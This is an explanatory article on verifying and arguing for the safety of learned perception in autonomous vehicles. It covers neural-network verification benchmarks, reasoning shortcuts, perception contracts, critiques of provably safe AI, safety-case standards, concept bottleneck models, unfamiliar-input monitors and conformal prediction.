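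For chatbots, a benchmark called safeNLP uses a language model to define the category. One of its two data sets concerns users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, because EU law requires chatbots to tell them. The designers rephrased each question in many ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the results. The tools then tested whether a small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Of 1,080 boxes, including some for medical questions, the best tools proved this for 418 and disproved it for 662. A counterexample is a point in the box, which may not correspond to any real sentence. A proof covers a new wording only if the language model turns it into numbers that fall inside a box. The tools verified a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, but not the much larger language model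 that supplies its input.

Until 2026, the contest's standard language for writing properties could not refer to several networks at once, so designers had to merge them into one. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version removes this restriction and that every benchmark in the main track already has a specification written in it. This makes properties like Xie's easier to write, but it gives no more reason to trust them.

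### Checking the training task

Researchers can verify the training task instead of the finished network, checking it for the shortcuts that the counting theorem describes. The counting program in rsbench does this by listing every combination of true concepts and passing the result to a logic solver. That works for a task with 3,125 combinations, but one rsbench task has 18 concepts with three values each, which gives about 387 million combinations.

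In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) examine which meanings a network's outputs could have without breaking any constraint in the task. In their example, a network has four outputs that should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The training data show only that the first and last add up to 3, and that the middle two do as well. If each digit is used once, there are four choices for the first output, which fix the last, and then two choices for the middle pair. Of the eight possible assignments, one is the intended one and the other seven are shortcuts.

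Their program first checks that the intended names satisfy the constraints, then excludes them and searches for any other solution. If it finds one, it picks an output on which the two solutions disagree and adds that output's correct name as a constraint. In the example, fixing the second output as 1 leaves two solutions, and then fixing the first as 0 leaves only the intended one. In practice, each added constraint is a piece of concept supervision, so the program identifies which labels developers should collect.

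A quicker test is to swap two names and check whether the constraints still hold, but it can miss shortcuts. A task passes if every such swap breaks a constraint. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task without shortcuts always passes, but that some tasks with shortcuts pass too. Their counterexample is a cycle of three, which a traffic light can illustrate. Suppose a network sees the three phases of a signal and learns only that amber follows green, red follows amber and green follows red. Swapping any two names reverses the order and breaks a constraint. But every constraint still holds if the network calls green "amber", amber "red" and red "green", and a car with these concepts would stop at amber and drive at red.

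Checking that a task has no shortcuts is hard in general. A program can quickly verify a shortcut it is given, but to show that none exists, it may have to rule out a number of possibilities that grows extremely fast with the number of concepts. For 21 concepts, there are 21!, or about 5 × 10¹⁹, ways to assign the names one to one. Takemura and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in the class coNP. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of such a problem quickly. Finding the smallest set of extra labels is also hard. These results concern the worst case, and a particular task may be easy.

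The team tested its program on eight tasks from rsbench. It stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if each name is used once | Labels needed for repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of the digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| BDD-OIA (real street images) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| Computer-generated street scenes | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | repair failed |

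Each check took at most about half a second. For the digit tasks, one or two well-chosen labels remove all the ambiguity. For BDD-OIA, the program needed 21 labels for 21 concepts, so the developers would have to fix the meaning of every concept themselves, with no help from the traffic rules.

That result is probably too pessimistic. For the street tasks, Takemura and colleagues used two to eight made-up samples instead of the full training data, and more data could rule out many shortcuts. The failed repair is puzzling. Each step should fix the name of one more output, so 21 steps ought to be enough, yet the program had not finished after 100. They attribute the failure to weak constraints, but it might come from how they encoded the task.

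The method also assumes that each output stands for one concept and that the only possible error is a wrong name, so it would miss a variable that tracks red lamps by day and red jackets at night. As with the counting theorem, a clean result applies only to networks that predict every label correctly.

### Proofs that assume a limit on perception error

A perception contract states how large a vehicle's perception errors can be before they endanger the vehicle. Engineers then prove that the vehicle is safe as long as the perception network's errors stay within that limit. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes the work of Sayan Mitra's group, which introduced the idea.

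A common test case is TaxiNet, a network that looks at camera images from a taxiing aircraft and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line. The following simplified version uses invented numbers. Let p be the true distance from the line in metres, e the error of the estimate, and w the distance that the wind pushes the aircraft in one second. Every second, the controller steers back by half the estimated distance:

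next p = p − ½(p + e) + w = ½p − ½e + w.

The aircraft has to stay within 5 metres of the line. If it is within 5 metres now, the estimate is off by at most 3 metres and the wind moves the aircraft by at most 1 metre, then its next position is at most 2.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 5 metres from the line. The same argument applies to every following second, so the aircraft never leaves the strip. The contract requires the estimate to be within 3 metres of the truth whenever the aircraft is in the strip. This limit is generous, and the proof does not depend on how the network works.

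Engineers still need data to show that the network keeps to the contract. They could photograph the taxiway from 3,000 randomly chosen positions, under randomly chosen conditions, and compare each estimate with the surveyed position. If every estimate is within 3 metres, the 3/n rule gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one image in 1,000 breaks the contract. But the proof requires every estimate during a journey to be good enough. The chance of at least one violation in 1,000 seconds of taxiing is at most 1,000 times the chance for one image, so a test on 3,000 images gives no guarantee for the whole journey. To limit the chance of a violation to one in 1,000 journeys, the engineers would need three million images without a violation. Consecutive video frames would not count as separate images, because they are nearly the same.

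Requiring every estimate to be accurate is stricter than necessary, since a single bad estimate seldom takes the aircraft off the taxiway. In 2023 Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed TaxiNet with probabilities instead. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network reports each position for each true position, measured on a set of images. They then used a program to calculate the probability of an accident from the table. They also computed confidence intervals for the entries, which matter a great deal for rare errors. If the network never reports "right of the line" in 300 images taken from the left, the measured rate is zero, but by the 3/n rule the confidence interval still extends to 1 per cent.

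A table of this kind doesn't record how long an error lasts. If five wrong readings in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of occurring, the risk is one in ten billion. But if low sun causes the error and lasts through all five readings, the risk could be close to 1 per cent. Wrong readings can also steer the aircraft into unusual positions and angles, where the images may differ from those in the measured set.

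Engineers can use a generator to prove a limit on the error instead of sampling. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator draws the view from a taxiing aircraft, and the controller network reads that image. The combined network has only four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the angle to it, and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. For each small region of these inputs, the tools had to prove that the output stays within a fixed margin of a simple linear formula, and they succeeded in 59 of 60 cases. A further proof about the aircraft's movement can then use the formulas and margins in place of the network, but only for taxiways as the generator draws them.

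A numerical limit suits distances and angles better than categories. In Tempe, the lidar located Elaine Herzberg, but the system never labelled her a pedestrian, and a contract about position errors would not have covered that failure. A contract for traffic lights might require the detector to report a red lamp while the car still has room to stop. Testers could measure how often it does so on roads where someone has recorded the state of the lamps.

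### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a general programme for formally verifying AI systems, which they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. In Jackson's formula E, S ⊢ R, the world model is E, the AI system is S and the specification is R.

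Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that people should build powerful AI that provably meets their requirements, and that this is the only way to guarantee control. They expected this approach to become feasible soon because advanced AI would do much of the verification. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explained that his standard for "provable" is stricter than persuading a judge. Harm must be impossible under the laws of physics, because even a superintelligent adversary cannot break them.

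This standard suits some requirements, such as a speed limit. If a car's motor cannot drive it faster than 15 miles per hour on level ground, the car will stay within that limit there whatever its software does. The standard is harder to apply to red lights, because physics describes the wavelength of the light, but whether the lamp applies to the car's lane depends on traffic law and how the road authority has arranged the signals.

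The online essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* uses driving to argue that provable safety is useful in the near term, without claiming that it solves AI safety in general. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, formalised Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping a safe distance from other vehicles, and proved that the rules are safe. A critic replied under *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* that a car with working sensors can follow these rules and still crash if the road is more slippery than the system estimates or the software misreads the road's layout.

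Engineers can account for a slippery road within the proof by assuming a range of braking rates. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres, and one that brakes at only 2 needs 100. A proof that allows for any rate between 2 and 8 covers both, but the car must then leave very long gaps even in dry weather. Engineers can't set a similar range for a misread road layout, because the possible errors have no natural order from small to large. If the proof had to allow for every misreading, the car could never move.

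Andrew Dickson argues more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, it would be very difficult to get models and starting data accurate enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world. He adds that engineers have known about these limitations for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification pay them so little attention. The taxiing example shows that a proof can be useful without a complete model of the world, since that proof needed only bounds on the wind and the perception error. But someone has to choose which quantities to bound and measure the bounds, and this becomes harder as the possible harms become more varied.

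Biology is the extreme case. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that some biological specifications in these proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes verified software but does not see it as a substitute for work on AI safety. Developers who built only verified software instead of generally capable AI would also be unable to compete.

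Omohundro has answered the critics with a proposal for driving. Engineers would model each level of the vehicle formally and prove that the levels together meet overall safety criteria, and manufacturers would publish certificates that a computer can check. Such certificates would solve a real problem, since VNN-COMP still accepts proofs that nobody has checked. But checking a certificate confirms only that its conclusion follows from its assumptions, and one of those assumptions could be that the detector reports every red light. Omohundro also argues that the reasoning models R1 and o3 are signs that automatic theorem proving and verified software will soon be powerful and widely available.

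Some evidence supports that optimism. The developers of Vibecheck, the tool that came second in VNN-COMP 2026, describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they had an AI system write much of the code. It finished less than 3 per cent behind the winner and gave no wrong answers in the main track, so AI can already help to build good verifiers. Progress on the other two parts of the programme is harder to find. The 2026 benchmarks with realistic images still define their properties by small changes to a labelled picture or by what a generator can produce, and Takemura and colleagues could specify the 21 street concepts only by labelling all of them.

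## Safety cases: combining named concepts, written rules and monitors

No single proof covers a self-driving car that has to find red lights, predict where pedestrians will walk and brake on wet roads. Engineers therefore split the claim that the car is acceptably safe into smaller and smaller claims, until a proof, a test or a measurement can support each one. They often draw the resulting safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, assumptions, evidence and the strategies used to divide claims. A reviewer can then question one branch at a time.

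### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard whose checking methods Salay and Czarnecki counted, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Engineers can call something a malfunction only if they have a specification of what the component should have done. A detector that misses a man in a wheelchair may not have malfunctioned in this sense, because the hardware works, the program computes the function that training produced, and nobody specified which images show a pedestrian. The current edition of the standard dates from 2018. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gave 2027 as the likely year of the next edition, which is to adapt the part on software to machine learning.

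The wheelchair case falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers hazards caused by gaps in a specification or inadequate performance by a component, even if nothing is broken. Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* that an argument satisfies the standard by showing that wrong outputs from the learned component will not lead to dangerous behaviour. Engineers therefore have to work out what the car will do when the detector is wrong, without having to define a pedestrian in pixels. The 2022 edition is still current, and ISO had a working draft of its successor in July 2026.

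A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI components in production vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It concentrates on machine learning but leaves out the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks. Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues, in *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, describe the recommended process as a cycle in which developers specify and collect data, choose a model, measure its performance against the safety requirements, look for the causes of its failures and start again. ISO has already marked the first edition of ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

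UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (third edition, 2023), also covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL prescribes the topics that a safety case must address, and manufacturers supply the claims and evidence. Manufacturers still need a way to show that a learned category has its intended meaning, and Costa de Araujo and colleagues report that engineers have not agreed on a method.

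### A safety case for a sign detector

Costa de Araujo and colleagues drafted such an argument for a motorway driving assistant. The assistant hands control back to the driver when it recognises a roadwork sign, so the dangerous error is to miss the sign.

The detector is a concept bottleneck model, a network that has to make its decision through named concepts. One network takes an image and outputs yes or no for each of 43 concepts, such as a white main colour, a triangular shape, the digit 8 or a construction-site symbol. A second, much smaller network receives only these 43 answers and classifies the image as one of 43 German road signs. The top claim in the safety case is that the detector meets its safety requirements, and the named concepts support four of the claims below it.

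| Claim | Support from the named concepts |
|---|---|
| The specification is good enough | A description of every sign as a list of concepts |
| The design suits the task | A layer that people can read, with written rules against impossible combinations |
| Tests show the required performance | Separate test results for the roadwork sign and for each of its four concepts |
| Engineers can detect failures in use | The same written rules, applied while the car drives |

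Costa de Araujo and colleagues divide the requirement "roadwork signs shall be detected" into six measurable ones. Two set minimum values for recall (the share of roadwork signs that the model finds) and precision (the share of its roadwork reports that are correct). The other four each set a minimum recall for one concept on these signs (white, red border, triangle or construction-site symbol). The minimum values are left open, so the safety case is a template that a manufacturer would have to complete.

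Using named concepts reduced accuracy somewhat. Over 50 training runs, the concept model classified an average of 97.3 per cent of test signs correctly, compared with 99.1 per cent for an ordinary network of the same design, so it made almost three times as many errors. Its recall on roadwork signs was about two percentage points lower. The best concept model missed one roadwork sign, which it misclassified as "yield", and the best ordinary network did slightly better.

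The cause of the single miss is visible in the concepts. The model recognised the white colour, the red border and the triangle but not the construction-site symbol, and a white triangle with a red border and no symbol is a yield sign. With an ordinary network, engineers would have had only the wrong answer to work from.

But the safeguards in the case would not have caught this error on the road. The written rules require exactly one main colour and one shape, at most one border colour, and at most three digits and three symbols. When the model took a partly hidden "priority road" sign for "no entry", the rules caught the error because the model had recognised neither a colour nor a shape. However, the rules reject only impossible signs, so they accept a wrong reading that describes a real one, such as a yield sign. For the same reason, they miss an error in which the model got seven concepts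 wrong and read a blurred ice warning as a blue, round "keep right" sign.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues also propose measuring how serious an error is by counting the wrong concepts. The missed roadwork sign involved only one wrong concept, so it counts as the mildest possible error, even though it was the one kind of error the safety requirement was meant to prevent. The count helps find images where the model gets many concepts wrong, but a safety case also needs a judgment of what each error would lead to on the road.

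To prevent this confusion, Heidemann and colleagues replaced "triangle" with two concepts, one for triangles that point up, like the warning signs, and one for triangles that point down, like the yield sign. The yield sign then differs from the roadwork sign in three concepts instead of one. If the model misses the symbol on a roadwork sign, it detects an upward triangle without a symbol, which matches no sign in the collection. The car still can't identify the warning, but the mismatch is a reason to slow down or alert the driver.

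### Whether the named concepts mean what they say

The weakest part of the safety case is the assumption that what the model learned matches the concept's name. Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the model learning the concepts properly, and that this is hard to establish when concepts are strongly correlated.

In the German collection, the stop sign is the only octagonal sign and the only one with the word "STOP", so the training labels for "octagon" and "STOP" are the same for every image. The "octagon" variable could respond to the letters, or the "STOP" variable to the shape, and still get a perfect score. Concept supervision cannot separate the two, and neither can a test on images from the same collection. The error would matter when snow covers the letters, because an engineer who relied on the name "octagon" would expect the car to recognise the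 sign by its shape, as human drivers do.

The labels add to the difficulty because the team assigned concepts to each kind of sign, not to each photograph. A stop sign whose letters are hidden behind a branch is still labelled "STOP present", so to match the label, the network has to infer the letters from what is visible.

The test results contain a few such mismatches. Of 12,630 test signs, the model identified all the concepts correctly on 12,288 and classified all of these signs correctly. It got at least one concept wrong on the other 342, yet still classified 57 of them correctly. In one of these 57 cases, it predicted a red border that the sign doesn't have, possibly because of the dark background. Costa de Araujo and colleagues call such cases particularly worrying, since a test of the final answers alone would count them as successes. Still, they make up only 57 of the 12,630 signs,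 and for ordinary photographs of German signs the concepts mostly agree with their labels.

Engineers could test a concept's meaning directly with images that show it without the concepts it usually appears with, such as a blank octagon or the word "STOP" on a round board. Heidemann and colleagues train a separate network for each concept, and for some concepts they also considered road signs from Belgium, Africa and the Arab world. These signs help if they combine shapes, colours and symbols in ways that German signs don't. Separate networks also let engineers retrain one concept without affecting the others.

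Road signs are the easy case because people designed them from a short list of colours, shapes and symbols. Costa de Araujo and colleagues expect pedestrians to be much harder because a pedestrian's features are subtle and difficult to list.

### Adding concepts to an existing network

Developers may not want to give up accuracy for a bottleneck. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, proposed looking for the concepts inside a network that already works. A layer of the network turns each image into a list of numbers. The method searches the space of these lists for a direction along which the layer's output lies far only when the concept is present. This direction then serves as an additional output, named after the concept.

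Engineers could write rules with these outputs, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian", use a verification tool to check whether the network follows them, and retrain it on the counterexamples. Schwalbe and Schels also suggest splitting a large network at the layer where the concepts appear, so engineers can examine perception and planning separately.

Their experiment was small. They trained a network to recognise 15 kinds of German road signs, which it did with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and then searched one of its layers for the digits on speed-limit signs. They scored each method by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true positions of a digit by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1. For the digit 3, the best training method scored 0.47 and some scored close to zero. The measure is demanding, since a method can detect a digit and still score poorly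 by misplacing it, but 0.47 would be weak evidence in a safety case.

An added output also supports a weaker claim than a bottleneck. In a bottleneck model, the decision can depend only on the named concepts. In an ordinary network, a direction in a layer's output may correlate very well with "digit 3" while the decision depends on something else, so reading the concept correctly does not explain the decision. Schwalbe and Schels would measure how much the decision changes when the layer's output moves along that direction. This addresses whether the network uses the direction, but not whether the direction represents "3" on signs unlike those in the test.

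### Written rules around a learned driver

A manufacturer can also write rules for the few things a car must never do and leave the rest of the driving to a learned planner. Chris Urmson, who heads the self-driving lorry company Aurora, describes this approach in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (2024). He says Aurora encodes hard traffic rules, such as stopping at red lights, as "invariants", conditions that must always hold, and its lorries learn the rest from expert drivers. He believes this is the only safe and viable approach, but his post contains no proofs or test results.

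A second post from the company (Bagnell, 2024, *AI Alignment*) explains how the software uses the invariants. Many times a second, the software proposes a broad set of manoeuvres, ranks them and carries out the best. The ranking mostly follows a learned estimate of what an expert driver would do, but the invariants also apply at this stage. Bagnell considers them most useful in situations too rare for the training data to cover, such as a car coming the wrong way down a motorway.

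This arrangement is less likely to exploit the detector's errors than a planner that only minimizes travel time, because experts don't look for ways to run red lights. But if the camera misses a red lamp, the written invariant is not triggered, and the learned ranking also favors driving on, as an expert who saw no red lamp would. Bagnell acknowledges this dependence, noting that an invariant like "don't depart the roadway" requires "a meaningful notion of 'roadway'".

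Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a large learned model that takes in camera, lidar and radar data and produces both unnamed internal numbers and a structured description of objects, their attributes and the road layout. The unnamed numbers carry details that a list of objects would omit, and engineers can check the structured description. A separate layer in the car verifies each trajectory before the car follows it.

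Waymo calls the result "proven, not just promised", but the evidence is mainly its mileage record, and the post does not list the rules that the layer checks or how often it rejects a trajectory. According to the post, the component that generates trajectories also generates signals for validating them. If the layer depends on those signals alone, it will miss any pedestrian that the learned model misses. The simulator Waymo uses to test its cars and the "Critic" that looks for bad driving are built on the same underlying model, so they could share some of its blind spots. An independent check would need at least one source of information that doesn't pass through this model.

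### A distance rule and the categories it needs

Some rules depend much less on learned categories than others. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rules that Strauss and Mitsch later formalised. Its best-known rule gives the gap a car needs behind another vehicle so that it can avoid a collision in an assumed worst case. The vehicle in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind speeds up for a moment before it responds, then brakes only moderately. The gap is

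d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where v is the speed of the car behind, u the speed of the vehicle in front, ρ the response time, a the highest acceleration during that time, b the braking that the car behind will at least achieve, and B the hardest braking of the vehicle in front. The first two terms are the distance that the car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance that the vehicle in front covers before it stops. If the result is negative, no gap is needed.

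Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. (The values are chosen for illustration.) Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres.

If the object in front is standing still, the last term disappears and the gap grows to about 65 metres. The formula contains only speeds, distances and assumptions about braking. The car has to detect a solid object ahead and measure its distance and speed, but it makes no difference whether the object is a van, a cow or a fallen tree. Radar and lidar can measure these quantities without a learned label.

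Even "solid" is a category, though. Cars need to drive through steam and over leaves, so their software has to judge which objects it may ignore. Waymo's car hit the utility pole in Phoenix after its software had given the pole a low damage score. "Ahead" also requires a judgment. In Tempe, Elaine Herzberg began to enter the car's lane only 1.5 seconds before the impact. The car was then roughly 28 metres away, about the distance it needed to stop with its brakes fully applied, and the brakes took time to reach full force. A rule that applied only to objects already in the lane would have started the braking too late. A rule based on her position and sideways speed, regardless of how the software classified her, could have started it earlier, provided the software had kept her tracking history.

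Other rules need much finer categories. RSS also covers right of way, which depends on lanes, signs and signals. To follow "stop at red lights", a system must identify the lamp's colour and the lane it controls. To follow "don't pass a stopped school bus", it must identify the vehicle type, its signals and the road layout. Distance measurements cannot replace these categories, so a safety case has to support them with concept tests or with a component that detects when they are unreliable.

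### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor can compare each new image with the network's training data and trigger a fallback if the image differs too much. The simplest version raises an alarm when the network's highest confidence score is low. This version can miss unfamiliar images, since networks can classify static with 99.99 per cent confidence, as Nguyen and colleagues showed.

In 2020 Weitang Liu and colleagues compared this simple monitor with one that uses all the network's raw scores. They tested both on a network trained on ten kinds of small photographs, with the alarm threshold set to give false alarms on 5 per cent of familiar images. The simple monitor missed 51 per cent of unfamiliar images on average, and the other missed 33 per cent. Additional training on a separate collection of unfamiliar images reduced the misses to about 3 per cent, though developers can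 only train on the kinds of unfamiliar images they have collected. These figures are for small photographs, not street scenes.

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would be far too high for a car. Suppose one image in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar and the monitor catches 67 per cent of those. Over 100,000 images, the monitor would raise 67 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in 75 would be real. At ten images per second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

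Engineers can reduce a monitor's false alarms by raising its threshold, which makes it miss more unfamiliar images, or by waiting until several images in a row cause an alarm, which delays the response. Uber's engineers accepted a one-second delay before emergency braking. Handing doubtful cases to people can also cause delays, as it did for Waymo during the San Francisco power cut. A safety case therefore has to include the harm from needless braking and blocked roads as well as the harm the monitor prevents.

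### Spreading confidence over rival meanings

An unfamiliarity monitor does not detect reasoning shortcuts, because a concept with the wrong meaning gives wrong readings even on familiar streets. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that makes a system uncertain specifically about such concepts, without requiring concept labels.

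BEARS trains several concept extractors one after another on the same action labels. Each new extractor trains for a high value of

fit to the labels + γ₁ × difference from the group's average + γ₂ × its own uncertainty,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are weights that the developers choose. The second term rewards an extractor for finding a different set of meanings that still produces correct actions. At the end, the system averages all the extractors' outputs.

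Suppose one extractor labels both red lamps and pedestrians "red light", and another labels both "pedestrian". Given an image of a pedestrian, their average puts about half the probability on "red light" and half on "pedestrian". The system still stops the car, because either label is a reason to stop. A single extractor with independent outputs cannot express this uncertainty. Both extractors recognise green lights correctly, so the average still gives those a high probability.

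Marconato and colleagues measured the result by calibration error, the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy. If a detector is 90 per cent confident on a group of images and right on 40 per cent of them, the gap is 50 points. On the dashcam frames of BDD-OIA, a system with a written rule scored 72 on actions and 34 on concepts. Its calibration error on concepts was 84 per cent, meaning it was almost always confident about them and mostly wrong. BEARS reduced the error to 58 per cent across all concepts, and from 75 to 14 per cent for the concepts behind "forward" and "stop". An ordinary ensemble, without the term that rewards different meanings, reduced the error across all concepts only to 79 per cent.

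In an easier test, the system had to add handwritten digits from 0 to 4, and the training data determined the meaning of 0 only. BEARS was correctly confident about 0 and uncertain about the other digits, while the rival methods were confident about nearly everything. The calibration error fell from 69 to 37 per cent for the digits and rose modestly, from 2 to 9 per cent, for the sums.

Better calibration does not make the concepts more accurate. If the ambulance's system gives "pedestrian" a 50 per cent probability at every red light, a cautious rule stops the ambulance every time, so its permission to pass red lights is useless. The uncertainty is more useful before the car is on the road, because developers can use it to choose which concepts to label. In a task with coloured shapes, 50 labels chosen using BEARS raised concept accuracy above 90 per cent, while randomly chosen labels levelled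 off at about 75 per cent.

The method needs five to ten extractors, and training time grows with their number. In theory, covering all possible meanings could take as many extractors as there are maps that fit the labels. If all the extractors agree on the same wrong meaning, their average will assign it high confidence and the method will miss the error.

### Sets of labels with a stated success rate

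Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that includes the true one at a rate chosen in advance. Statisticians call this rate coverage, which is different from the coverage of the training data.

Suppose a detector gives a probability to each of four states of a traffic light: red, amber, green and unlit. Engineers want sets that include the true state at least 90 per cent of the time. They take 19 labelled images that the detector did not see in training, and for each one they calculate

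score = 1 − probability that the detector gave to the true state.

A high score means the detector did badly. The threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If the threshold is 0.70, the set for each new image contains every state with a probability of at least 0.30. A clear image with 97 per cent on red gives the set {red}. An image with 55 per cent on red, 35 on amber, 6 on green and 4 on unlit gives {red, amber}. The car can stop whenever the set includes red.

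The rate follows from how the scores rank. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20. The chance that it is among the lowest 18 is therefore 18 in 20, or 90 per cent. This is true however good or bad the detector is, but a bad detector produces larger sets, which cause needless stops in traffic.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, extended the method to systems with concepts and a written rule. They build one set for the concepts and another for the final answer. Then they remove from the first set every combination of concepts that leads to an answer outside the second, and from the second set every answer that no remaining combination produces. If each original set includes the truth 90 per cent of the time and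 the rule is correct, both revised sets include it at least 80 per cent of the time.

In a test on chest X-rays, the concepts were symptoms and the answer was the number of symptoms present. The system had been trained with concept labels. The revised sets contained 2.9 combinations of symptoms on average and included the true one in 83 per cent of cases, while the system's single best guess was right in 47 per cent.

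The sets can also reveal a shortcut. In the MNIST-EvenOdd task, with a system trained only on sums, the concept sets contained all 100 pairs of digits before the revision and about 12 afterwards. The network's digit predictions had not excluded any pairs, so the remaining pairs were those that add up to one of the likely sums. Such a set does not overstate certainty, but it shows that the learned digits contributed no usable information.

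Conformal prediction for concepts still needs some labelled concepts, at least to set the threshold. The prediction sets also become hard to handle when there are many concepts. Twenty-one yes/no concepts have about two million combinations, and Bortolotti and colleagues give BDD-OIA as an example of a task where listing them becomes a bottleneck. Their standard version also divides the permitted error among the concepts. If the total permitted error is 10 per cent, each of 21 concepts may fail only about 0.5 per cent of the time, which makes every set larger. A variant that uses a different kind of statistic avoids this division.

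The guarantee does not hold under distribution shift. If the 19 images came from ordinary daylight and the car now drives into low sun, the argument about ranks no longer applies, because the new image could not equally well have been one of the 19. If the detector gives the true state a probability below 30 per cent in four out of ten such images, the sets include the true state only 60 per cent of the time. The output does not show that the guarantee has failed, and the sets may even be small if the glare makes the detector give a wrong state a high probability.

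The rate is also an average. Even if low sun makes up 5 per cent of both the images used to set the threshold and those on the road, the rate could be 60 per cent in low sun and 90 per cent overall. Engineers can set a separate threshold for low sun, but a rate suited to red lights, such as 99.9 per cent, requires at least 999 labelled images in each condition. With fewer, the set has to include all four states every time. The car must also recognise which condition it is in, and it would probably have to learn the category "low sun" from examples.
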